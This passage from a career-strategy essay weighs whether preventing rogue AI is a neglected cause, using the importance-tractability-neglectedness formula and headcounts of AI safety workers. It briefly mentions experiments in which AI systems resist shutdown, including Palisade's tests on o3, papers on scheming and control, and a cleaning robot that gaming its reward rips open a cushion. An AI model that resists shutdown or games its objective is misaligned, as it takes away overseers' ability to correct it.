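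These categories don't nest neatly, because people define them differently. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on iterative alignment, which means nudging a model towards better behaviour by training it on its outputs. That is almost as many as the field growth analysis counts in all of technical AI safety, which is roughly 600. The analysis lists only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, so it evidently leaves out most of the companies' training teams. Either choice can be defended, because such training is both safety and capabilities work.

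The same thing happens with individual organisations. The analysis counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, but one of its members replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant to governing the most advanced AI. Another commenter thought the analysis missed many academics who work on safety without using the label. Todd's figure of thousands for misalignment alone is larger than the analysis's figure for all AI safety.

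Where to draw the boundary depends on what the student wants to know. To learn whether somebody has already taken the best opportunities, the student should count the people who might do the same work, whatever they call it. That count may include a professor who studies why neural networks behave unexpectedly but never mentions rogue AI, and may exclude a misuse specialist at an AI safety organisation. The right count may therefore differ for a programmer and a lawyer, even though both want to prevent the same catastrophe.

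### Neglected solutions to popular problems

Many people can work on a problem while nearly all of them ignore a good way to solve it. Governments and charities spend large sums on preventing nuclear war, for example, but very little on preparing to grow food without sunlight if smoke from a war blocked the sun and crops failed. A donor who ruled out nuclear war as too popular a cause would miss this neglected solution.

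In global health, a problem can be crowded while a good solution to it is neglected. 80,000 Hours has used the mass immunisation of children as an example of a crowded area, because governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously. But immunisation is a solution to the problem of disease. If charities spent the same money on useless treatments instead, disease would be just as crowded a problem, but immunisation would be neglected and an excellent solution to fund.

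Problems and solutions can't be sharply separated. Malaria is a problem within global health, bednets are one solution to malaria, and getting bednets to a remote village is another problem. A student can therefore ask how crowded the work is at several levels, though the answer gets harder to know as the options narrow. One effective altruist suggested rainforest preservation as an ignored solution to climate change, and a reader replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions.

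Some approaches to AI safety are also much more crowded than others. Someone who joins a company's post-training team will work on a method with hundreds of other people. Arb Research estimates that unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, has 10 to 50 full-time equivalent researchers, and that the learning-theoretic agenda has three. So "rogue AI is neglected" could be misleading advice for someone considering the post-training job and accurate for someone considering the learning-theoretic agenda. That agenda may have so few researchers because it is difficult, unfashionable or wrong, and it's impossible to tell which from the headcount.

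The crowdedness of the wider problem still matters, because a neglected method is most valuable when the crowded ones are likely to fail. If nuclear war becomes less likely, preparing for its aftermath does less good in expectation. Similarly, if iterative alignment turns out to be enough to keep advanced AI under control, the world will have less need of a mathematical theory of agents.

Students also have to choose a subject years before they choose a method. A cause such as rogue AI is broad enough to plan a degree around, but particular methods can become popular and then fade before the student graduates. Arb Research describes work on emergent misalignment, where training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others, as a new agenda that quickly produced many results. A first-year student could not have planned to join it a few years earlier. It makes sense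 for students to consider how crowded the cause is when choosing a degree, and to leave the question of how crowded a method is until they choose a job.

### Who will arrive later

All these counts describe the present, but Oesterheld points out that future contributions matter too. The field growth analysis finds that the number of people in technical AI safety has been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, a student who starts a four-year degree because the field is small would graduate into one about twice the size.

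The newcomers could raise or lower the value of the student's work. If they would soon have done the same research, the student has only brought it forward a little. That may still matter a great deal if dangerous systems arrive before the newcomers do. Early researchers can also produce the tools and training that later ones depend on, as people who studied pandemics before the coronavirus may have done. A small field that is about to grow therefore offers a different opportunity from one that will stay small, even if both have 1,100 people today.

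## The argument from neglectedness, step by step

The students' argument is a shortened version of a framework that effective altruists use to compare causes. Funders drew up the framework as a checklist, and 80,000 Hours later turned it into a formula. The formula is true of every problem, neglected or not, so concluding that a neglected problem is a better choice requires further premises, some of which are easy to leave out.

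### From a checklist to a framework

In 2012 GiveWell, known for recommending charities, was looking for causes that very large donors might support. It did this through GiveWell Labs, a project that later became Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* that choosing causes had been the project's main focus for the previous few months.

GiveWell thought most foundations picked their causes "from the heart" and asked hard questions only afterwards. It guessed that this first choice accounts for most of the variation in how much good a philanthropist does. Among other things, it looked for causes that lacked other strong funders. Some donors avoided global health because they assumed the Gates Foundation was already finding the best opportunities. GiveWell called this reasoning only partly valid, because good results from existing funders also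 suggest there is room for more.

By the following year, GiveWell (2013) was asking three questions about every cause: what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. It wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance and tractability. So a cause would not have met the original criterion just because few people were working on it.

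80,000 Hours adapted the idea for careers. In *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, Todd (2013) warned that even someone with all the influence in the world would achieve little by using it on the wrong opportunity. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, an early ranking, gave research into comparing causes 5 for importance, 4 for tractability and 5 for being uncrowded. In 2014, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* listed importance, tractability and crowdedness as criteria for how promising a political cause looked.

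*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, gives the mathematical version and credits Coefficient Giving with creating the framework. 80,000 Hours dates the article to April 2016, with revisions up to 2019. In one revision, described in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation stopped scoring tractability by qualitative judgement and redefined tractability as the percentage of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it.

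### How funders and advisers applied it to AI

In 2014, when he worked at GiveWell, Alexander Berger applied the three criteria to global catastrophes in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. American philanthropists were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that got more than single-digit millions. AI was one of his three leading candidates, along with pandemics and geoengineering, but he expected it to deserve less money than the other two. Karnofsky added a note that he thought AI considerably more promising than Berger did.

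Coefficient Giving's brief 2015 investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, to pass on to researchers. Two older groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had about $1 million a year.

When Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the problem was extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He had long considered it important and neglected, and his biggest reservation had been tractability. He changed his mind partly because he now thought there was at least a 10% chance that, within 20 years, AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Conversations with researchers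 had also persuaded him that useful technical work could start straight away. Meanwhile, Musk's gift had made the field more crowded, so AI risk rose on Open Philanthropy's list while it was becoming less neglected.

Later figures show the field growing while advisers went on calling it neglected:

- In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) called work on the risk "mostly neglected" and put total funding well under $10 million a year.
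- In 2022, Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, put spending at about $50 million in 2020 and the number of people at about 300. He judged the problem moderately tractable.
- More recently, Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, put the number of researchers on alignment and control at about 1,000. He acknowledges that AI risks have become less neglected, but still thinks far too few people work on them.

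Whether these numbers support the same conclusion at 300 people and at 1,000 depends on how the three criteria fit together.

### The formula

80,000 Hours wants to know how much good an extra unit of resources would do, where a unit might be a dollar or a year of someone's work. Since this is hard to estimate directly, it splits the quantity into three factors:

good done / extra unit = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit)

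From left to right, the factors on the right-hand side are importance, tractability and neglectedness.

Suppose 200 people work on preventing a disease. Solving 1% of the problem would save 50 lives, and a 1% increase in staff would solve 0.1% of it. One more person is a 0.5% increase in staff, so that person would save 50 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 lives.

The neglectedness factor is 100/R, where R is the number of units already at work. Doubling the number of people from 200 to 400 would halve the factor from 0.5 to 0.25. The factor is undefined when R is zero, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. This rarely matters, since 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

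"% of problem solved" is on the bottom of the importance factor and the top of the tractability factor, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way. This leaves good done per extra unit, which is the left-hand side of the formula. The formula is therefore an identity, like annual pay equals pay per hour times hours per week times weeks per year. Such a formula is true by definition, but it gives no actual figure until someone estimates the factors.

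Suppose someone recounts the staff in the disease example and finds 400 people. This halves neglectedness, so if tractability is unchanged, a newcomer saves 1.25 lives. But if a careful trial had already shown that a newcomer saves 2.5 lives, the recount wouldn't change that result. It would mean that a 1% increase in staff solves 0.2% of the problem, twice as much as people had thought. The formula fits both cases, so to choose between them you need to know whether tractability changes as a field grows.

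### Logarithmic returns

The usual assumption is that doubling the resources solves the same share of the problem whether the field has 50 people or 5,000. Cotton-Barratt, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, calls this the "law of logarithmic returns". He proposes that it tends to hold, over a reasonable range, in areas that contain many different problems, such as a field of research.

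Cotton-Barratt had earlier argued that something similar often holds for a single problem of unknown difficulty. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of work or ten thousand, the solution may be about as likely to come between the tenth and twentieth years of work as between the thousandth and two-thousandth. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same chance of success. Other patterns are possible, and only evidence can show which one a field follows.

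Under this assumption the total impact of a field is k ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that differs between causes. Doubling the resources adds

k ln(2R) − k ln R = k ln 2,

which is about 0.69k whatever the size of R. The impact of one more person is roughly the slope of the curve, and the derivative of k ln R is k/R. So if k stays the same, doubling the field halves what a newcomer achieves.

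The constant k combines importance and tractability. A 1% increase in resources adds about k/100, so k is 100 times the product of those two factors. In the disease example, k is 100 × 50 × 0.1 = 500. A newcomer therefore saves 500/200 = 2.5 lives when 200 people are already working, as before, and 1.25 lives when 400 are.

80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* uses the same assumption in its rule of thumb that if two problems are similar in scale but one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder.

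### From 400 workers to 1,100

AI safety had about 400 full-time workers in late 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, though the two estimates define the field slightly differently. If k stayed the same, a newcomer's impact fell from k/400 to k/1,100, a factor of 2.75.

R could also mean all the work ever done on the problem, rather than the number of people working on it now. 80,000 Hours illustrates the difference with malaria. Bednets wear out after about two years, so current spending matters most, but a vaccine only has to be invented once, so all past research counts. Research on controlling AI is more like the vaccine. The choice of definition hardly affects the example if the field has grown by a steady percentage each year, because the total years of work then grow in the same proportion as the headcount.

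But k may not have stayed the same. If it also rose by a factor of 2.75, a newcomer in 2025 would do exactly as much good as one in 2022. There are several ways that could happen:

- **The risk looks larger.** A student who put the chance of catastrophe at 4% in 2022 and puts it at 11% now has raised k by 2.75, provided that researchers can remove the same share of the risk.
- **It looks nearer.** Karnofsky used to worry that the important methods in AI would change so much that early safety research would be irrelevant. That worry fades if dangerous systems are close and resemble today's. Todd reports that since 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the arrival of human-level general AI has shortened from 50 years to five.
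- **It looks more tractable.** Researchers can now run experiments on systems that actually resist shutdown, which was impossible in 2016.

Smaller changes can combine. If the risk looks twice as large as before, and doubling the effort would remove a share of it 1.4 times as large, then k is 2.8 times as large.

It could also have fallen, because a nearer danger leaves less time for slow research, and companies may have already solved the easier problems for commercial reasons. People also differ in how much reason they have to revise k. Someone who in 2022 already expected dangerous AI within ten years has learned less from the new forecasts than someone who expected it in 2070.

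### Why a bigger cause should be more crowded

Suppose a planner has 1,100 people to divide between two problems, and k is ten times as large for one as for the other. Moving someone does good as long as k/R is higher where they are going than where they came from. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

k₁/R₁ = k₂/R₂, so R₁/R₂ = k₁/k₂.

That puts 1,000 people on the bigger problem and 100 on the smaller one. A newcomer would then do the same amount of good on either, even though the bigger one is ten times as crowded. So with logarithmic returns, the best division gives each cause resources in proportion to its k.

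In a real example from Coefficient Giving, cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding, at over $80 billion a year against $800 million. If deaths were a good measure of k, cancer should get eight times as much money as tuberculosis, and at current funding levels the next dollar for tuberculosis research would do about 12.5 times as much good as the next dollar for cancer research. Deaths are only a rough measure, because doubling cancer research might solve a larger or smaller share of the problem than doubling tuberculosis research, but that difference would have to be large to offset the gap.

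The same reasoning applies to rogue AI. A student who thinks k is ten times as large for rogue AI as for pandemic prevention should prefer rogue AI until it has ten times as many people working on it. If the student thinks k is the same for both, they should switch to pandemic prevention once more people work on rogue AI.

Todd says that AI risks get less than 1% as much investment as global health, and that their existential scale matters too. He concludes that working on them is plausibly 100 times as impactful as working on one of the best health programmes. On the logarithmic model, if both causes had the same k, a hundredth of the funding would produce a factor of 100 by itself. Neglectedness could therefore account for most of his estimate, with little added for the size of the danger, but the estimate would fall quickly if funding for AI safety caught up with funding for global health.

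### The premises

Written out in full, the students' argument runs like this:

1. Rogue AI is a very important problem.
2. Few people work on it.
3. Little money goes to it.
4. Returns diminish, so each added person or dollar achieves less than the one before.
5. The field can put a newcomer to use.
6. Other people's choice to work elsewhere doesn't show that the work has little value, and they won't soon fill the gap.

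Therefore, one more person would do more good by working on rogue AI than on most other problems.

We assume for the sake of argument that the problem is very important. Counting the people and money devoted to it can't settle whether it is, because researchers disagree too widely about the odds of catastrophe.

The argument needs a premise about money as well as one about people because either can make up for a lack of the other. 80,000 Hours scores a problem on whichever measure makes it look more crowded. If 1,000 people and $10 billion a year go to a problem, 80,000 Hours uses the money score because most of the resources are money. A small field with a very rich funder may therefore be less neglected than it looks from its headcount.

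The step from these figures to the conclusion depends on diminishing returns. If the thousandth researcher achieved as much as the tenth, it wouldn't matter how many people already worked on the problem. 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish in most broad areas, though it says they might increase when fewer than 100 people work on an issue.

The formula assumes that the field will use each extra unit of resources, which is easy to overlook. A graduate who applies for fifty AI safety jobs and gets none has added nothing to R. A field can also have plenty of willing people but too little money, or the reverse. According to Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute received about 300 applications in 2015, asking for nearly $100 million in total, for a grants programme that Musk had funded with $10 million. Some of the proposals were presumably weak, but the shortfall suggests that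 another donor could have been very useful at the time, while another applicant might only have competed for the same money.

The premise about other people's choices contains two claims. One is that they aren't staying away for a good reason. In his 2014 note, Karnofsky guessed that so little was happening because people were failing to act when action might help, rather than because they were justifiably confident that nothing needed doing yet. Berger thought the lack of attention was "not dispositive" because society might ignore a real danger. Much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to future generations, who can't hold today's institutions to account, and the rest is spread so thinly that no group has much incentive to campaign for it. That explanation fits rogue AI fairly well, though it would also fit if the danger weren't real. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness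 is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons.

The other claim is that people won't arrive later and do the work anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* includes this in its definition of neglectedness, which covers how much effort others *will* invest in a problem. In 2015, Coefficient Giving saw a substantial risk that others would do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand, which would make early efforts redundant.

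Cotton-Barratt (2015) makes a similar prediction in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* but reaches a more encouraging conclusion. He argues that because more people will probably join later and returns diminish, it is better, all else being equal, to work early and to focus on risks that might arrive early. These views are compatible, since early work is redundant only if the newcomers arrive before the danger does.

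The premises are not equally necessary. A large enough k can make up for a crowded field, but if the field can't use a particular student, that student's work achieves nothing however large k is.

### Counting neglectedness twice

The double counting in the water-treatment example can also raise a cause's score. Someone may call a problem tractable because hardly anyone has worked on it, and then multiply by neglectedness as well. Under 80,000 Hours' definition, tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. The neglectedness factor already accounts for the fact that doubling a field of ten people takes far fewer new people than doubling a field of 10,000.

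The error is easy to make because the everyday meaning of "tractable" depends on crowding. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2014 that he couldn't assess tractability entirely apart from crowdedness, since gaps in existing work are a reason to hope that a newcomer will make a difference. This overlap is harmless in a discussion of which causes look promising, but when the factors are multiplied, counting crowding twice can make a cause look ten times better than it is.

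80,000 Hours gives a sounder reason to hope for easy progress in an unexplored field. A problem that nobody has tried to solve may turn out to be easier than people think, and the first attempts will help show whether it is. This reason depends on uncertainty, so it weakens as evidence comes in. After a decade of research on controlling AI, students should judge tractability from what that research has achieved.

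Work that helps with a problem by accident can also be double counted. Few scientists aim to prevent ageing, but much of ordinary biomedical research helps to prevent it. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect work out of its measure of neglectedness and lowers the tractability score instead, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A student could include indirect work in the headcount, as long as the tractability estimate uses the same headcount. For rogue AI, the indirect work includes much of what companies do to make their products follow instructions. Someone who leaves out the employees doing this work should expect doubling the dedicated field to solve a smaller share of the problem.

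### From a score to a decision

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much impact, so it can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries.

In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, an essay she wrote as a Harvard student, Rachel Sadoff reports 80,000 Hours' 2018 scores of 15 for scale, 7 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. She objects that a solvability score of 4 means doubling the effort would reduce the risk by only 1%, which she calls negligible.

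On 80,000 Hours' tables, a scale score of 15 means that solving the whole problem would lower the risk of extinction by about three percentage points. Doubling the effort would achieve 1% of that reduction, or 0.03 points. A neglectedness score of 7 corresponds to roughly 300 people, so each additional person would lower the risk by about 0.0001 points, or one in a million. With eight billion people alive, each additional person would save an expected 8,000 lives.

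Sadoff's complaint about the inputs is harder to answer. She says 80,000 Hours neither cited nor explained its figure of up to a 10% chance of serious catastrophe. If the true scale is a hundredth of what the organisation assumed, the 8,000 lives become 80, and careful estimates of the other two factors won't correct the error. 80,000 Hours itself advises readers not to put weight on absolute figures like these and to take the total with "a lot of salt".

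Under this scoring system, a difference of three points or less between two problems counts as a close call, and reasonable confidence in the ranking requires a difference of at least four points, which is a factor of 100. AI safety's growth from 400 people to 1,100 is a factor of 2.75, or about 0.9 points, which is small by that standard. If rogue AI was six points ahead of another cause before, this growth alone wouldn't change the recommendation, and if it was only one point ahead, the scores were already too close to settle the question.

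The framework works better as a filter. GiveWell planned to spend about 20 hours on an initial look at each cause and about three months on the few that seemed most promising. Karnofsky thought his team could judge all three criteria only roughly, so he favoured causes that clearly stood out on one and did reasonably well on the others. Coefficient Giving says that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can have an especially large effect, but it will also fund work in a crowded field if the cause is important enough.

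A student has to consider whether they would be good at the work, which a funder can mostly ignore. 80,000 Hours suggests adding as many as four points for personal fit. Someone who would be exceptional at preventing pandemics but has neither the skills nor the motivation for AI safety should therefore work on pandemics, unless AI safety is ahead by a factor of more than 100 on everything else.

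## How many people work on the problem

Part of the students' argument is that few people work on rogue AI. This is hard to check because nobody keeps a register of these people, and estimates differ several-fold. The estimators disagree partly about who counts and partly about how many such people there are.

### The main count

The most detailed estimate, the field growth analysis of September 2025, gives a total of 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one). About 600 do technical work, such as running experiments on models, and about 500 do non-technical work, such as policy research and campaigning. For 2022, the same analyst estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

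The analyst used web searches and an AI research tool to list organisations that work on AI safety, and found about 70 technical ones and 45 non-technical ones. The analyst then looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, and made what the analyst calls an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). More than half of the technical organisations have five or fewer FTEs, and a couple of the entries are single researchers. A guess can be off by far more for Google DeepMind, which has about 4,000 staff and doesn't publish how many of them work on safety, than for a group of three.

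### How fast the field is growing

The growth rate of 21% a year comes from a curve that the analyst fitted to technical staff numbers from 2010 to 2025. The true rate is probably higher, because the analyst assumed that every organisation had as many staff in its first year as it has now, which inflates the early numbers and makes later growth look slower. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing this research then, and the analyst agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high.

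The two headcounts imply faster growth, about 26% a year for technical staff (from 300 to 600 in three years) and about 40% a year for the whole field (from 400 to 1,100). But these rates are probably too high, because the second search was wider. In 2022 the analyst counted only researchers, and defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk. The 2025 list also includes campaigners (such as the 20 FTEs at Pause AI) and people researching misuse. The 2022 figure for non-technical researchers was also uncertain. One reader who reviewed a draft of the list argued for about 55 instead of 93, partly because two listed organisations had no full-time research staff.

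In 2022 the analyst's model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% fewer than the analyst counted in 2025. The field may have grown faster than expected, or the analyst may have found people who had been there all along. The second explanation has some support, because the 2022 work implied that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, while the 2025 work implied more than 100. The assumption about constant staffing explains some of that difference. But if each search finds people the last one missed, the latest search has probably missed some too. A reader who extrapolated from the past revisions suggested that the true 2025 figure was 50 to 100% higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

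### People missing from the list

The reader who objected that the analysis misses many academics was a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley. The analysis listed 10 technical FTEs at that centre, where the researcher would have put 18. If it counts little more than half the technical staff at a well-known centre devoted to the subject, it probably leaves out a computer science department with two interested professors.

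80,000 Hours also thinks the total is too low, because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. 80,000 Hours had popularised the smaller numbers, but its 2022 estimate of 300 people had a wide 90% confidence interval, from 100 to 1,500.

The technical list also has a gap in its coverage of China, with one research group at Peking University and hardly anything else from the country. It omits Tsinghua University, which had authors on 145 English-language AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, more than Stanford's 93 or Berkeley's 87, according to *AI safety*, a data page from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. It also omits Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute with a dedicated safety programme.

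The missing Chinese researchers may not add up to many full-time jobs, though. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from October 2026, reports that the country's largest safety institutions are government or government-backed bodies that mainly do other things. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, also builds its own language models. Independent groups have few staff, and graduates who worry about AI are still expected to get a "real" job eventually. The analyst counted ten FTEs at the China AI Safety and Development Association and none at Tsinghua, but ChinaTalk describes the association as a network of people who already work at Tsinghua and other institutions.

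### People on the list who do something else

The non-technical list includes several organisations with broad interests: the European AI Office (50 FTEs), the Leverhulme Centre (25), Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20), the Ada Lovelace Institute (15) and the AI Now Institute (15). In 2022 a reader said a reliable source had told them that well under ten of the Georgetown centre's researchers focused on safety.

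These five bodies account for 125 of the 489 non-technical FTEs. If only a quarter of their work is relevant, as a member of the Leverhulme Centre guessed was true there, excluding the rest would remove about 90 FTEs. The technical table also lists Apart Research twice by mistake, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Removing the larger entry as well brings the total reduction to about 130 FTEs, or 12% of the field. The omissions are probably much larger than that, so 1,100 is more likely to be too low than too high as a count of FTEs in AI safety in 2025.

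That figure is too high as a count of people working on rogue AI. The technical list includes firms like Lakera and Gray Swan, which the analyst files under AI security, a field that mostly protects systems from people who attack or abuse them. But the labels don't reliably separate the two kinds of work, since AI security also includes Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown tests on o3. The UK's AI Security Institute has 50 technical FTEs and tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Both criminals and rogue systems could use these abilities, so splitting those 50 people between misuse and rogue AI would be fairly arbitrary.

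### Safety staff at the large companies

The number of technical staff is most uncertain inside the AI companies. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety. They declined to say, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

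The field growth analysis includes only 105 FTEs at these companies: 85 technical staff, plus ten non-technical staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It includes no policy staff at Anthropic and nobody at xAI. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. The analyst tried to include only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on understanding the insides of models. Glass.ai also looked for people who keep products secure or stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, and it included temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs for a reward, so many of the 373 have nothing to do with rogue AI.

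OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff at the company "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of every key team. That may be true, since an engineer who trains a model to be more honest could have any job title. But companies also have an interest in looking careful, and nobody can check a firm's claim that everyone there works on safety.

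One researcher wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic employed a clear majority of AI safety talent, weighted by skill. The field growth analysis puts 40 of about 600 technical FTEs at Anthropic, or 7%. Both could be right only if Anthropic's safety staff were far more skilled than everyone else's, so the analysis probably missed many of them.

Company publications don't settle how many people work on the problem. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had an AI model judge from titles which of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not searched. Companies also rarely publish the research that makes their best models more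 capable, so the safety share of their publications is weak evidence of how much of their research is about safety.

### What academics publish

Publications are a better guide to safety work at universities, where researchers have to publish to keep their jobs. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports Georgetown's finding that less than 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses data to the end of 2023, found a particularly big jump in safety research in the final year, from a very low base.

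The share is now much higher at the top of the field. In 2019 the leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 2,701 papers, of which nine (0.3%) were about AI safety. In 2026 ICLR and ICML alone accepted 11,979 papers, of which 999 (8.3%) were about safety. An AI model classified the papers by their titles and abstracts, and the line between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as stopping models from making things up, is blurry. But a rise from nine papers to nearly a thousand is too large to be explained by classification errors. These shares aren't directly comparable with the Georgetown figures, which cover AI research of every quality.

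A list of safety organisations would miss the people who wrote most of these papers. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with a readable full text, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2019, five out of nine did. The search probably missed about a tenth of these links, which is too few to change the proportions much.

This allows a crude estimate of the technical researchers outside the list. If each of the roughly 800 papers without a known link took one person-year, they add 800 FTEs to the 600 on the list, for a total of 1,400. The estimate is higher if outsiders need as many people per paper as the safety organisations, whose 600 people produced 150 papers. At four people per paper, all 954 papers would take about 3,800 people. This is surely too many, because safety organisations put much of their work into blog posts, reports and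 preprints that never go to a conference. An academic group that publishes mainly at conferences would need fewer people per paper.

The share of safety papers about rogue AI also depends heavily on what counts. Across all years, 34 papers were about scheming and deception, nine were about control, which aims to keep a system from doing damage even if it tries to, and five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them. These three topics deal with rogue AI most directly, and they make up 2% of the safety papers. The biggest topics were interpretability, the study of how models work inside, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. If those two count too, along with agent foundations and research on overseeing, testing and monitoring advanced systems, the share is 63%.

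### Set against the people who build AI

CSET, the Georgetown centre on the non-technical list, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. It trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs in postings, then used employee profiles to estimate how many people hold such jobs. The count includes people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems but not those who only use AI at work, so it is narrower than most earlier counts.

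The field growth analysis counts 1,100 people, or one for every 470 of these developers, although the 1,100 are spread worldwide and the developers are all in the United States. But most of the developers do work unrelated to creating a possible rogue AI, presumably including training models to forecast a supermarket's sales. The staff of the leading AI companies are a better comparison, and Glass.ai found that about one in thirty of them works on safety.

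That ratio may not be improving. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or roughly 78% a year, which is higher than any of the growth rates for AI safety. Much of that growth was probably in sales and support, so research on more powerful models may not have grown as fast.

80,000 Hours thinks about as many people work on all major AI risks as work for one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. A reader of the field growth analysis mentioned that Britain alone had nearly 700,000 full-time-equivalent green jobs. The analyst replied that the Apollo programme took around 400,000 people, whereas Newton worked out the law of gravitation by himself. Installing a million heat pumps takes a lot of people however clever they are, but solving a research problem may not.

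### Whether academic work makes the field much larger

In 2020, most estimates put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety below 100. One effective altruist argued that these estimates left out most of the relevant work. Between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, and if even a small part of their work helped to control very advanced systems, it might match everything the dedicated researchers did.

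The argument depends on two overlaps. Some capabilities work also makes today's systems safer, and some work on today's systems will help with far more powerful ones. In the model, the relevant share of academic AI research is

(capabilities share × overlap with short-term safety × overlap with long-term safety) + (short-term safety share × overlap with long-term safety).

Suppose that 90% of 90,000 academics work on capabilities and 10% on short-term safety. Suppose also that 10% of capabilities work helps with short-term safety, and that 5% of short-term safety work helps with the long-term problem. The share of work that helps with the long-term problem is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.95%, which is 855 people. In the 2020 model, each unit of this work is also 80% less effective than dedicated work, which leaves the equivalent of 171 dedicated researchers. That would have been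 more than the whole technical field at the time. But these inputs are illustrative, and if 0.5% of short-term safety work helps with the long-term problem instead of 5%, the result falls to 17.

Commercial AI development might overlap with alignment research. For example, if a cleaning robot's makers reward it only for removing dust, it may rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. They can't sell the robot until they find a better way to tell it what people want, so they have a commercial reason to work on a small version of the alignment problem. Methods that work for the robot may or may not work for a system that understands its makers' intentions and has reasons to hide its own.

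Several people who worked on AI safety replied that very little would carry over. One thought that the hardest problems needed focused attention, and that people working on something else would rarely solve them by accident. On this view, the few dedicated researchers were doing perhaps 70% of the useful work. Another critic estimated that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions didn't help people understand how models work, because it aimed to make users trust a system and often produced little more than pretty pictures. The person who made the 2020 argument later said that the numbers were probably wrong but the argument was sound.

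Another reply is that every cause gets accidental help. Some of the research in universities' large animal science departments bears on whether a hen can suffer, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. If accidental help enlarged every cause by the same proportion, counting it wouldn't change which causes rank as most neglected. But it probably enlarges small causes proportionally more, so counting it would make AI safety look less neglected compared with climate change, though perhaps not compared with other tiny fields.

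This reply works for someone ranking causes. It works less well for a student who wants to know whether someone else will soon do the research they have in mind, since that depends on how many people will actually enter the field. The 2020 argument also predicted that academics would do more and more safety research until they dwarfed the dedicated field. Judging by conference papers, that has largely happened. These academics now contribute deliberately, since a paper on alignment training is about alignment whoever funds it. The critics' doubts about whether this research helps with the worst risks still apply, but they also apply to some of the work at dedicated organisations.

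### A range for each definition

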